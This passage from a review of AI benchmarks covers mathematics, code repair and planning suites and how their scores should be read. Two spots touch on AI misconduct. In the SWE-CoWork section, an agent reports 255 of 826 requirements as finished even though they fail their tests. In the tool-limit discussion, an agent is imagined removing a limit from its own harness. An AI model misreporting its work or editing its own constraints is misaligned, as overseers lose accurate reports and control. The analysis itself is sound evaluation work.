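AIME, USAMO, miniF2F and FrontierMath Tier 4 can no longer distinguish the strongest systems from one another. ArXivMath, which takes its questions from new research papers, still separates the strongest systems from weaker ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45.7% on it in October, about half of GPT-6.1 Sol's score. ArXivLean leaves the most room for improvement, even though it includes only theorems whose proofs someone could reasonably write in Lean. Without that filter, models score close to zero.

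AI systems have also begun to solve problems that mathematicians could not. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra had helped solve long-standing open problems by the time of its release. This makes it harder to build a difficult suite in the usual way, by collecting problems that experts can solve and models can't. Models are likely to end up solving nearly all the problems in any fixed set built that way.

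A famous proof can't replace a suite, because people hear about it only after it succeeds, and it doesn't show how often the system fails or what it can do on an ordinary budget. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents a suite that tries to combine the two. It has 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026, and a system must prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget. Nobody had the answers when the suite was made, so no model could have memorized them, and Lean can check a proof without an answer key. But once somebody publishes a solution, later models can train on it. A score of zero is also hard to interpret, because the problems may be slightly too hard or far too hard.

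ArXivMath handles this by releasing new editions and retiring each one after three months. In the August edition, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that had just resolved an open problem.

### Why test a coding agent on mathematics?

Few people need a coding agent to solve competition problems. Developers who test one on mathematics usually want to learn how well it reasons, or whether a change meant to improve its coding has made it worse at other tasks.

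The case for using mathematics to test coding agents' reasoning is that debugging, like mathematics, takes many dependent steps, and one false step can ruin the result. But mathematics problems are short and precisely stated, while a programmer often has to find the relevant part of a large project and work out what a vague request means. Strength in one therefore doesn't guarantee strength in the other. In Lee's comparison, described earlier, GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. A rise in an agent's AIME score is evidence that it has improved at mathematics, but a claim that it has improved at debugging needs separate evidence.

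It is easier to use a mathematics suite to check for harm, because the developer only hopes that the score won't fall. Even a saturated suite can detect a fall if it is large enough. For a model that scores 95% on GSM8K, the standard deviation due to chance is about 0.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a fall of three points. On the 30 AIME problems, the same fall is about one problem and could easily be due to chance.

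A model can improve on an easy suite while getting worse at harder problems. In *From Reasoning to Code*, Pennino et al. (2025) trained a small coding model to solve word problems by writing programs. When it wrote in the programming language Lisp, the share of GSM8K problems it solved within four tries rose from 57% to 87% after training. But on GSM-Symbolic questions with two added clauses, standard training cut accuracy from 58.8% to 20.1% when the prompt included one worked example. The two results aren't directly comparable because the prompts and metrics differ, but a developer who looked only at GSM8K would have missed the decline. Changing the training reward largely prevented it.

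This kind of check matters most when the weights change. If an agent has rewritten only its harness, the base model's mathematical ability is unchanged, so a lower score points to a fault in the prompts, tools or control code.

### When the agent writes a program

A coding agent may solve a mathematics problem by search instead of reasoning through it. To find the two positive whole numbers that add up to 20 and have the largest product, it can write a short program that tries all 19 pairs. This proves the answer if the program is correct, because there are finitely many pairs. For arbitrary positive real numbers, the program could only test examples. The agent's success shows that it can turn a problem into a search and code the search correctly, but it doesn't require the idea of writing the numbers as 10 + *d* and 10 − *d*.

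Writing programs can also remove a difficulty that the suite was partly measuring. Długosz and colleagues asked the eight models with significant changes to write Python functions instead of calculating in prose, and large numbers no longer had a significant effect on any of them. For one model, phi-2, the gap between old and new questions also disappeared, which suggests that it had struggled with arithmetic rather than with understanding the problem.

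Limits on tool use can then affect the score. Dekoninck and colleagues at first allowed 20 tool calls for each problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. When they raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. An agent that removed such a limit from its own harness would become more useful, but its base model would be no better at mathematics. The AIME gain in Meng and colleagues' experiments raises the same question of whether the agent or its base model improved. Testing the old and new versions both with and without tools would help to separate the two effects.

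Since August 2026, MathArena has run every model in a coding harness with Python and mathematical software but no internet access, because people now use models that way. This makes its scores more relevant to coding agents but less informative about unaided reasoning.

Mathematical and coding skills are especially hard to separate in Lean, because the agent edits a file, runs the checker, reads the errors and tries again, much as it would when repairing a program. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Claude Opus 5.5 leads on ArXivLean because it is better at coding than GPT-6.1 Sol, which does better than Opus on problems graded by their final answers. The explanation is plausible, but Opus's lead is only 25 problems to 19, out of 53, so much of it could be due to chance.

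## Code repair suites and the skills they measure

Code repair begins with a report that a program misbehaves. A programmer has to understand the report, reproduce the fault, find the code that causes it, change that code, and check that nothing else has broken. A suite tests repair to the extent that its tasks require these five steps.

Coding suites often mix repair with other tasks. A programming exercise, such as writing a function that sorts a list, starts from a blank file and a full description, so there is no fault to find. Adding a feature requires finding the right place in an existing project, but nothing is broken, and the hard part may be deciding what to build. Terminal tasks, such as configuring a network by typing commands, may not involve changing a program at all.

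Agents that fix bugs equally well can differ widely in how well they add features. *WideSWE* (2026), a suite of changes that span several software projects, reports results separately for each kind of work. A GPT model in OpenAI's Codex harness passed 75.0% of the tests for bug fixes and 83.6% of those for features. Claude Opus, in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 74.3% and 39.8%. A single average would have hidden how close the two agents were on bug fixes. The harness explains little of the gap on features, because GPT still passed 80.1% of the feature tests in Claude Code. The percentages are of tests, not tasks, so projects with many tests count for more.

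### From failing tests to bug reports

Researchers were collecting bugs to test repair programs long before language models could write useful code. Defects4J, from 2014, contains real bugs from open-source Java projects, each with the developers' fix and at least one test that exposes the bug. QuixBugs, from 2017, contains 40 short algorithms in Python and Java, each with a mistake on a single line. Repair programs of that period usually started from a failing test, so they didn't have to interpret a bug report or reproduce the bug.

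SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues published in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code. A user who finds a problem opens an "issue" that describes it in ordinary language. A developer with a fix submits a "pull request", which contains the changed code and often new tests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. To make a task, the researchers take an issue that a merged pull request resolved and restore the project to its state before the fix. The agent receives the old code and the text of the issue, but not the pull request or its tests.

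OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the pull request then supplies the grader, which consists of two groups of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place. They check that the agent has solved the problem.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human fix. They check that the agent hasn't broken something else.

An attempt succeeds only if every test in both groups passes. But Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, that the grader runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so a patch can break code elsewhere and still pass.

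The tests also check only the finished code, so an agent that guesses the right fix gets the same credit as one that reproduces the fault and traces its cause. This method collects some feature requests along with the bugs, because a missing feature, like a bug, makes a test fail before the change and pass after it.

### A repair task from SymPy

One task OpenAI shows concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS`, which turns text into an algebraic expression, crashed when given `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The user's report contains a few lines of code that trigger the crash, the line that failed (`hit = kern in s`), and Python's message that the variable `kern` was "referenced before assignment".

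The report doesn't specify what `kernS` should return, but the agent can easily infer that it should return the expression in the text. Running the user's code reproduces the fault, but locating the cause takes a little more thought. Python gives this message when a program reads a variable before any line has set it, so the agent has to read `kernS` and find out how the program can reach the failing line with `kern` still unset.

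Then the agent has to choose a fix. Setting `kern` to an empty string at the start of the function would stop the crash, but the failing line would always set `hit` to true in these cases, because Python treats the empty string as part of every string. A careful programmer would check how the function uses `hit` and give it the right value. Finally, the agent should run SymPy's existing tests to see whether other inputs still work.

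The hidden fail-to-pass test checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. OpenAI's reviewers judged the report clear and the test fair.

This is real repair, but the user had already done a good part of it by finding an input that caused the crash and copying out the line that failed. Brand and Denain add that some reports suggest a fix. They regard this as normal for open-source projects, and they are right that it doesn't make the tasks unrealistic, but it does make a pass weaker evidence of skill at diagnosis.

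Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) and similar model announcements report scores on tasks that come with a written request. *SWE-sweep* (2026) gives agents whole projects without one, so they have to find the bugs themselves before fixing them. Luna, one of OpenAI's less capable models, fixed 1.6% of the known bugs in a first attempt at a very high reasoning setting, and ten independent attempts together fixed 4.1%. Agents often opened or edited the files that contained the bugs without fixing the bugs, and 28 repairs passed the tests partway through a run but failed them at the end. Because each project contained several bugs, the low scores can't be attributed to the lack of bug reports alone, but they do show that finding unreported bugs needs to be tested separately from fixing reported ones.

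### How OpenAI chose the Verified subset

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. In one, a user of the scikit-learn library asked why a function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test required the function to warn that the setting was out of date, using wording the developers had chosen while discussing the pull request. An agent that saw only the question had almost no chance of producing that wording.

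In 2024 OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench researchers to remove such tasks. It had 93 developers experienced in Python review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers independently reviewing each one. The reviewers rated each task from 0 to 3 on two possible faults, a description too vague to work from and tests that would reject valid solutions. They also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for the fix.

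OpenAI discarded a task if any one of its three reviewers gave it a rating of 2 or 3. Reviewers flagged the description in 38.3% of tasks and the tests in 61.1%. Counting other faults as well, the review removed 68.3% of tasks and left about 540. To make the 500-task SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take more than an hour and drew the rest at random.

GPT-4o solved 16% of the original suite and 33.2% of Verified in the best harness OpenAI tried. Average scores also rose among tasks with the same estimated difficulty, most clearly among the easier ones, which suggests that the review had removed many impossible tasks and not just hard ones. But the review also removed the tasks that most required working out what a vague report means, which is part of repair. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes faulty tests that survived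 the review.

### Small fixes in a few familiar projects

Most tasks in Verified are small. The reviewers estimated that 39% would take less than 15 minutes, and Brand and Denain found that the human fixes for these changed five lines on average. Another 52% would take between 15 minutes and an hour, and their fixes changed 14 lines on average. About 8% would take one to four hours, and their fixes changed 50 lines. Only three tasks would take longer.

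The time estimates may be too low. The research organisation METR had engineers fix four of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are far too few to correct the estimates, which are for engineers who know the project well, and METR's engineers may not have. The line counts are firmer evidence that the fixes are small.

An Amazon analysis cited by Brand and Denain classified 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). On average, a fix changed fewer than two functions. The suite favours such tasks because it was built from pull requests that each resolve one issue and include tests, and these are usually small, isolated repairs.

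The tasks also come from few software projects. Django, a framework for building websites, accounts for nearly half of them, and the five projects with the most tasks account for more than 80%. An agent that solved 90% of the Django tasks and 50% of the others would score about 70%, which would not show how well it did on either group. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and much of this public code was probably in language models' training data.

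Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that saturation would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python projects on their own. The suite has since become saturated. *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of the original tasks in an early test, whereas the best score on Verified is 97.0%, which leaves about 15 failures. Even if all 15 were among the 45 tasks rated as taking more than an hour, the agent would have solved the other 30.

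The prediction was sound for familiar public projects, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the suite "Flawed". A high score is much weaker evidence of skill with private code or other languages.

### What later suites add

Later suites differ from Verified in their sources, their languages and the kind of work they require. Berndt and colleagues describe most of the later suites listed in the table. *SWE-Residual* (2026) reuses 90 of DeepSWE's tasks and lists their languages.

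| Suite | Tasks and source | Languages | Grader | Main skill added | Repair suite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300, from GitHub issues in 42 projects | Nine | Tests | Repair beyond Python | Yes |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619 at first release, from 17 libraries | JavaScript | Tests | Using images and video to understand a fault | Yes |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865, from 41 public and private projects | Several | Tests | Longer changes, some in private code | Partly |
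| DeepSWE | 113, newly written for 91 projects | TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript, Rust | Hand-written tests | Building a lot from a short description | No |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 150, written by maintainers of 36 projects | Many | Tests, other checks and a language model | Meeting a project's standards | No, mixed |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66, made for the suite | Varies | Tests | Operating a computer by commands | No |
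| Aider Polyglot | 225 programming exercises | Six | Tests | Writing short programs in several languages | No |

Only Multilingual and Multimodal are repair suites in the same sense as Verified. Like Verified, they draw on resolved issues, so they may contain a few feature requests. SWE-bench's website now lists 480 Multimodal tasks, so scores on that suite should be reported with the version used. SWE-bench Pro has labels that separate bug fixes from enhancements, so one can report a repair score, but the usual overall score combines them.

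People wrote DeepSWE's tasks from scratch, so there is no earlier pull request for an agent to copy. The tasks require larger changes than repair tasks usually do, and their descriptions are shorter. An agent that improves on DeepSWE has become better at building things in existing projects, which involves navigation and testing but not necessarily diagnosis.

FrontierCode grades more than whether the code works. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down what a change must satisfy before they would merge it. Cognition checks the agent's own tests by running them on the original code, where they must fail. For a bug fix, this comes close to grading whether the agent reproduced the fault, which SWE-bench doesn't grade. Other checks limit which files the agent may change, and a language model judges readability and style.

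Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds tasks on patching security flaws and making code faster, along with more checks for thoroughness. For example, a report may describe a bug in one part of the code when a similar part nearby has the same bug. A thorough agent would find and fix both. This makes locating the fault more demanding, and a hidden test written only for the reported case would not detect whether the second bug remained.

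Terminal-Bench includes many tasks other than code repair. Its first release included data analysis, network configuration and games. One task in version 4.0 is to rebuild part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, so that it gives the same answers at least 5,000 times faster. The task description states the required behaviour and speed target in detail. The task requires excellent engineering, but the agent doesn't have to diagnose a fault.

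Aider Polyglot involves even less repair. Brand and Denain group it with suites of isolated problems that models solve from scratch. In the usual setup, a model gets a second try after seeing which tests failed, so it may have to correct its own code, but it never has to find a fault in a large project that somebody else wrote.

Scores from autumn 2026 depend heavily on the choice of suite, and even on its version. All the scores below come from Cognition, which makes both FrontierCode and the model SWE-2.

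| Model | DeepSWE 1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 53.3% | 42.8% | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| SWE-2 | 73.0% | 50.0% | 23.9% | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5% | 44.2% | 17.7% | 88.3% | 21.5% |

SWE-2 is about level with GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE and slightly ahead on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but 31 points behind on Terminal-Bench 4. Both versions of Terminal-Bench test work in a terminal, so that label can't explain the reversal. The newer tasks are harder and different, and they reveal a gap between the models that the older ones hardly show. Claude Opus 5.5 leads FrontierCode 2.0 with 45.5%, so agents still have plenty of room to improve.

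Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, so comparing the two models' scores in the table is useful for studying improvement. SWE-2 scored between 4.5 and 6.2 points higher on all five suites. That is better evidence of a general gain in coding than a large rise on one suite would be, although none of the five tests repair alone.

### Requirements, design, review and maintenance

A bug report usually tells the agent what is wrong, but in many jobs a programmer first has to find out what people want. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan et al., 2026) places agents in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues who each know only part of what is needed. The suite has 101 assignments in 101 real projects, across 11 programming languages. The agent starts with a short note and has to question colleagues, search workplace records, resolve contradictions and write the code.

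KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), a German trade press article on the study, reports that the reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code on average. The tasks are large development projects rather than repairs, although the grader uses fail-to-pass tests in the same way.

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
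| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The two columns differ partly because an assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. An agent with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of ten requirements would meet all ten only 11% of the time. Unfinished work can also be close to done. Among 165 partly completed versions of DeepSWE tasks in *SWE-Residual*, 88 failed only one to three tests. But for a customer who needs the whole assignment, the average test result can't replace the completion rate.

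To see how much of the difficulty came from gathering requirements, Lei and colleagues gave two models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. The share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points for both, but neither completed more assignments. Gathering requirements was therefore part of the difficulty, but not all of it. With 101 assignments, the experiment could have missed a small improvement in the number completed.

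In its runs, Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Of the failed tests that the researchers could match to a requirement, 56% involved one that the agent knew about but had implemented wrongly or incompletely. Of 826 requirements that it reported as finished, 255 failed their tests.

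A language model played the colleagues, and people might have given more helpful answers or less helpful ones. GPT-6 Astra also classified the behaviour in Opus's runs, so the detailed breakdown is less certain than the test results. Still, the finding that 31% of finished requirements failed depends on the tests and the agent's own report, and it concerns checking the work, the last step of repair.

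Tests can also miss design flaws. In one FrontierCode task, the agent had to create a helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line through the new function and the others directly. The output was correct, but if somebody later changed where the function sends its messages, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a reason to reject the change, though it would have passed ordinary tests of the output.

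Reviewing code means judging someone else's change, including whether the project should have it at all. *The End of Code Review* argues that agents can replace human reviewers, and calls rising SWE-bench scores the most direct evidence of what agents can do. It also surveys tests of reviewing itself, which are much more relevant to that claim. An agent can write a good fix and still miss a mistake in someone else's code, especially when no failing test points to it.

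A repair task ends when the tests pass, so it can't show whether the code will be easy to change later. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents extend code over a series of steps and measures how its structure and length change. It found that quality problems accumulated. SWE-CI, described in Engineer's Codex's *Most Coding Agents Break 75%+ of Their Own Fixes Over Time*, follows real Python projects through an average of 71 consecutive changes over 233 days. Most of the 18 models broke working code on at least three quarters of the 100 tasks, and only Claude Opus models avoided this on more than half. A newer model may do better, but a higher score on single repairs wouldn't be enough to show that.

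## Planning suites and the skills they measure

A programmer fixing a bug has to work out what to do first and which steps depend on others. Planning suites test this skill in small artificial worlds where a program can check every step.

Most of them use classical planning, in which the whole starting situation is known and each action always has the same result. A classical planning problem has four parts:

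- A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Any other fact is false.
- An action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.
- The start is one particular state.
- The goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end.

In symbols, an agent can take action *a* in state *s* only if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the next state is

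$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

where del(*a*) contains the facts that the action makes false and add(*a*) the facts that it makes true. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state contains the whole goal. It is optimal if no valid plan costs less.

### A three-block example

Researchers usually write these problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file describes the domain, meaning the kinds of fact and action that exist, and another gives the objects, start and goal of a particular problem. In the best-known domain, Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time between a table and stacks of other blocks. This is the action of putting a block on the table:

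```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (holding ?x)
  :effect (and (on-table ?x) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x))))
```

Suppose block c is on block a, while a and b are on the table. The goal is to have a on b. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. Four actions solve the problem:

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Main effects |
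|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack c from a | c is on a, c is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds c, a is clear |
| 2 | Put down c | The hand holds c | c is on the table, the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up a | a is on the table, a is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds a |
| 4 | Stack a on b | The hand holds a, b is clear | a is on b, the hand is empty |

A plan that omits step 2 would try to pick up block a while the hand still holds block c. A validator catches this by applying the actions in order from the first state. The hand isn't empty at the second action, so the validator rejects the plan. The standard validator, VAL, also reports the first failing step and its unmet preconditions, as *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) describes. VAL doesn't need a reference plan, so it accepts any valid plan.

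Even specialists can miss a precondition. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) illustrate their notation with three blocks on the table and the goal of putting block a on block b. Their plan has one action, stacking a on b. Under the rules above, that plan fails because the hand has to pick up block a first.

### What PlanBench tests

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, used templates to turn PDDL problems into English. They then converted the models' plans back into PDDL and checked them with VAL. Their suite has eight kinds of test, and these five are the most relevant to coding agents:

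| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-4's score on Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | Write any valid plan | 34.3% |
| Cost-optimal planning | Write a cheapest plan | 33.0% |
| Plan verification | Judge whether a plan works and, if not, identify a fault | 58.6% |
| Plan execution | Predict the state after a series of actions | 31.8% |
| Replanning | Write a new plan after an unexpected change | 48.1% |

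A valid plan can be longer than necessary. In one example, a yellow block was on an orange one, a red block was on a blue one, and the goal was to have orange on red. GPT-4 moved yellow out of the way, but then unnecessarily took red off blue before stacking orange on red. Its plan used six actions when four would have been enough.

Some of the remaining tests involve very little planning. In one, the prompt contains a solved example that differs from the new problem only in the order of the goal's facts, so a model can copy the plan. InstructGPT-3, an older model, scored 77.8% on this test but 6.8% on plan generation, so an average over all eight tests would partly measure copying.

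### Disguised names

Words such as "stack" and "table" may help a model even if it doesn't use the stated rules. To test this, Valmeekam and colleagues made a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. Picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". Another version uses random strings instead of words. The prompt still gives every precondition and effect, and the problems are identical for a classical planner, a program that searches for plans.

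GPT-4's score for plan generation fell from 34.3% to 4.3% when misleading words replaced the original names, and to 2% when random strings replaced them. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its success with the original names was more likely due to pattern matching than to reasoning, which should still work when the names change.

*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports a more direct sign of recall. A model trained on ordinary planning problems produced no valid plans for a disguised version of Blocksworld. It tended to answer with the original Blocksworld actions, which the disguised version didn't contain.

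### Results for reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored higher than earlier language models. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that the model solved 37.3% of the problems with random strings and took an average of 111 seconds a problem. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each.

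These problems have at most five blocks. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 much harder tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They gave each model one attempt at each task and no tools, and later added newer models to the comparison.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
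|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu won a track at the 2023 International Planning Competition, so it is a strong baseline. But it had only 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory on one processor core for each task, while the models needed far more computing power. The models' performance also varied between types of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of the 45 about coordinating planetary rovers, compared with 31.

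Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the domains despite their random names, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, but never recognized the other four. The random names reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it often recognized and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its success had depended on recognizing a familiar game, the drop should have been much larger in the second group. Gemini attempted each task only once, so luck may have affected the totals, but this is good evidence that most of its planning ability doesn't depend on recalling a known domain.

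Finding the cheapest plan is harder. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked Gemini 3 Pro to gather blocks from separate towers into one. If the bottom block of the new tower is already on the table, the lowest possible cost is

$$C_{\text{opt}} = \sum_{b \in T} 2\,d(b) + 2(|T|-1)$$

where *T* is the set of blocks in the new tower and *d*(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of *b* at the start. Clearing away a block takes two actions, and so does adding one to the new tower. In the three-block example, one block covers a and none covers b, so the cost is 2 + 2 = 4.

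Gemini found optimal plans for some problems with more than 100 blocks to gather, while the classical planners had difficulty at about 25. Gemini solved about 58% of these problems and found an optimal plan for 21%, so only about a third of its valid plans were optimal, although Bohnet and colleagues describe its plans as close to perfectly optimal. When each tower held two of the blocks to gather, the share solved optimally fell to 10%.

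The newest models show a similar gap between valid and optimal plans. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each made 960 attempts at puzzles whose shortest solutions take 10 to 40 moves. Without tools, all three produced a valid plan every time, so a suite that checked only validity would give them the same score. But their plans were longer than necessary, by an average of 8.3 moves for Astra, 9.7 for Fable and 13.0 for Opus.

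### Constraints, state and surprises

A PDDL problem specifies its constraints exactly, while natural-language suites also test whether an agent can extract them from an ordinary request. NATURAL PLAN includes trip planning and calendar scheduling. In a scheduling task, for example, if Ana is free from 9 to 11 and Ben from 10 to 12, an hour-long meeting has to start at 10. The prompt contains all the facts, such as flight connections or calendars. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) points out that the score therefore doesn't depend on using tools.

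TravelPlanner requires the agent to search for transport, accommodation and restaurants, then write an itinerary that fits the traveller's budget and other wishes. This is closer to real work, but a failure is harder to interpret because the agent may have misread the request, missed a flight in the search or scheduled two things at once.

*ACPBench* (2024) instead breaks planning into seven kinds of question, generated from PDDL. A question might ask which actions are possible in a given state, or which facts are true after an action. These questions test whether a model keeps track of state. In the three-block example, a model that wrongly treats the hand as empty after unstacking c will probably get the next step wrong. But good answers to separate questions don't show that a model can put together a long plan. A model with 8 billion parameters also matched large ones after training on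 the tasks, so such training can raise the score considerably.

In ALFWorld, an agent types commands to move around a simulated house and complete tasks such as cleaning a mug and putting it on a shelf. It can't see inside closed cupboards, and the mug may not be where the agent expects, so it has to explore and recover from surprises. In PlanBench's replanning test, the prompt describes the unexpected change, whereas an ALFWorld agent has to notice it. SelfImprove-Bench, a suite of tests for self-improving agents, uses games as planning tasks.

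A programmer has to find the requirements in a vague request, remember which files have changed, and respond when a test fails unexpectedly. PDDL suites are a good test of keeping track of changes, but they hardly test the other two skills.

### Do disguised names reveal recall?

The argument that agents rely on recall starts from the fact that the rules are in the prompt. An agent that plans from them should do equally well whatever the names are, so if its score drops sharply when the names change, it must have been relying on something other than the rules.

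But people also struggle with disguised problems, and this isn't taken as evidence that they can't reason. In 1985, psychologists reported that people took up to 16 times as long to solve a disguised version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, as to solve the original. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that people reason more reliably when a problem's content supports the logic.

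Less is known about how people perform on Blocksworld itself. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that 39 of 50 participants solved a problem with ordinary names, and all 11 who failed wrote plans that broke a rule. It reports no human score for the disguised version, so it can't show whether GPT-4's drop was unusually large.

The comparison with people shows that a drop when names change is compatible with planning, but it doesn't show that a model was planning. Debnath and colleagues renamed the facts of Blocksworld a few at a time, leaving the optimal plans unchanged. The share of valid plans from Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible in the current state. It may have been able to search for a plan but lost track of what the strange words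 meant.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* gives objects random names but keeps the names of actions, on the grounds that disguising the actions would test symbol manipulation. This is a sensible compromise for testing how an agent plans in ordinary language, but it is less useful for testing whether the agent can follow completely unfamiliar rules.

Disguised names may also hide less than intended. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) found that o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 could mostly translate them back to their ordinary meanings when asked. Names chosen specifically to cause errors still steeply lowered the scores of other reasoning models, especially on Blocksworld, so a model's score with one set of strange names doesn't guarantee the same score with another.

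GPT-4's sharp drop in performance is strong evidence that it depended on familiar words, and weaker evidence that it was recalling plans. The results of Corrêa and colleagues show that some language models can plan without familiar words. The size of the drop still matters to anyone who wants to use an agent in a system where the names of functions and settings may mean nothing to it.

### When the agent uses a planner

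A coding agent can solve a planning puzzle by writing a program instead of working out each move itself. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, an essay on a different study that included block puzzles, questions why anyone should judge a language model by itself when it can write such a program. The Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks takes 1,023 moves, which a short script can list without the mistakes a person would make writing them all out.

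This is a good objection to calling such an agent incapable. But it changes what the score measures, in a way that depends on how much of the work the agent does:

- **The task supplies PDDL and the agent calls a planner.** The planner does all the searching, and the score measures little more than whether the agent can run a program. If an agent built on GPT-5 began calling Scorpion Maidu under the same limits, its score on the 360 disguised tasks would rise from 152 to 234, with no change in how well GPT-5 plans.
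- **The task is in English and the agent writes the PDDL.** The score now measures modelling, which means turning a description into exact actions and rules. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes an agent that does this, with up to 50 rounds of editing and feedback.
- **The agent writes its own solver.** The score measures whether the agent can find a method that works for a whole family of problems and program it correctly.

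Modelling is a skill, and mistakes in it can be hard to see. Suppose an agent translates the Blocksworld rules but forgets that the hand must be empty before it picks up a block. The planner will return the faulty plan from earlier, which picks up block a while still holding block c. That plan is valid under the agent's version of the rules, so the grader has to check it against the original rules.

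*Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (Merler, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write their own solvers. The agents could experiment in simulators of robot tasks, such as packing objects or clearing a path, and had $20 of model usage to write a program for each task. The researchers then froze the program and ran it on 100 new cases with no language model available. On the 16 tasks with a hand-built planner, that planner succeeded in 47% of cases. Programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 56%, those by Claude Opus 5 in 82% and those by GPT-6 Astra in 95%.

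The programs did the planning during the test, but the agents had discovered how to do it, so they deserve credit for more than coding. Some of the harder tasks, such as sweeping many small objects, remained largely unsolved. These results don't transfer directly to PDDL suites, because robot tasks also require reasoning about shapes and forces.

The names in a planning problem may matter less when a model answers by writing a program. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), models wrote programs to guide or carry out planning, and in several settings the programs solved more problems when the PDDL names were meaningless. A drop in score under disguised names therefore depends partly on how the agent answers. Testing an agent both with and without a solver helps to show what has improved, as does testing with and without tools on mathematics suites.

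### Do repair suites measure planning?

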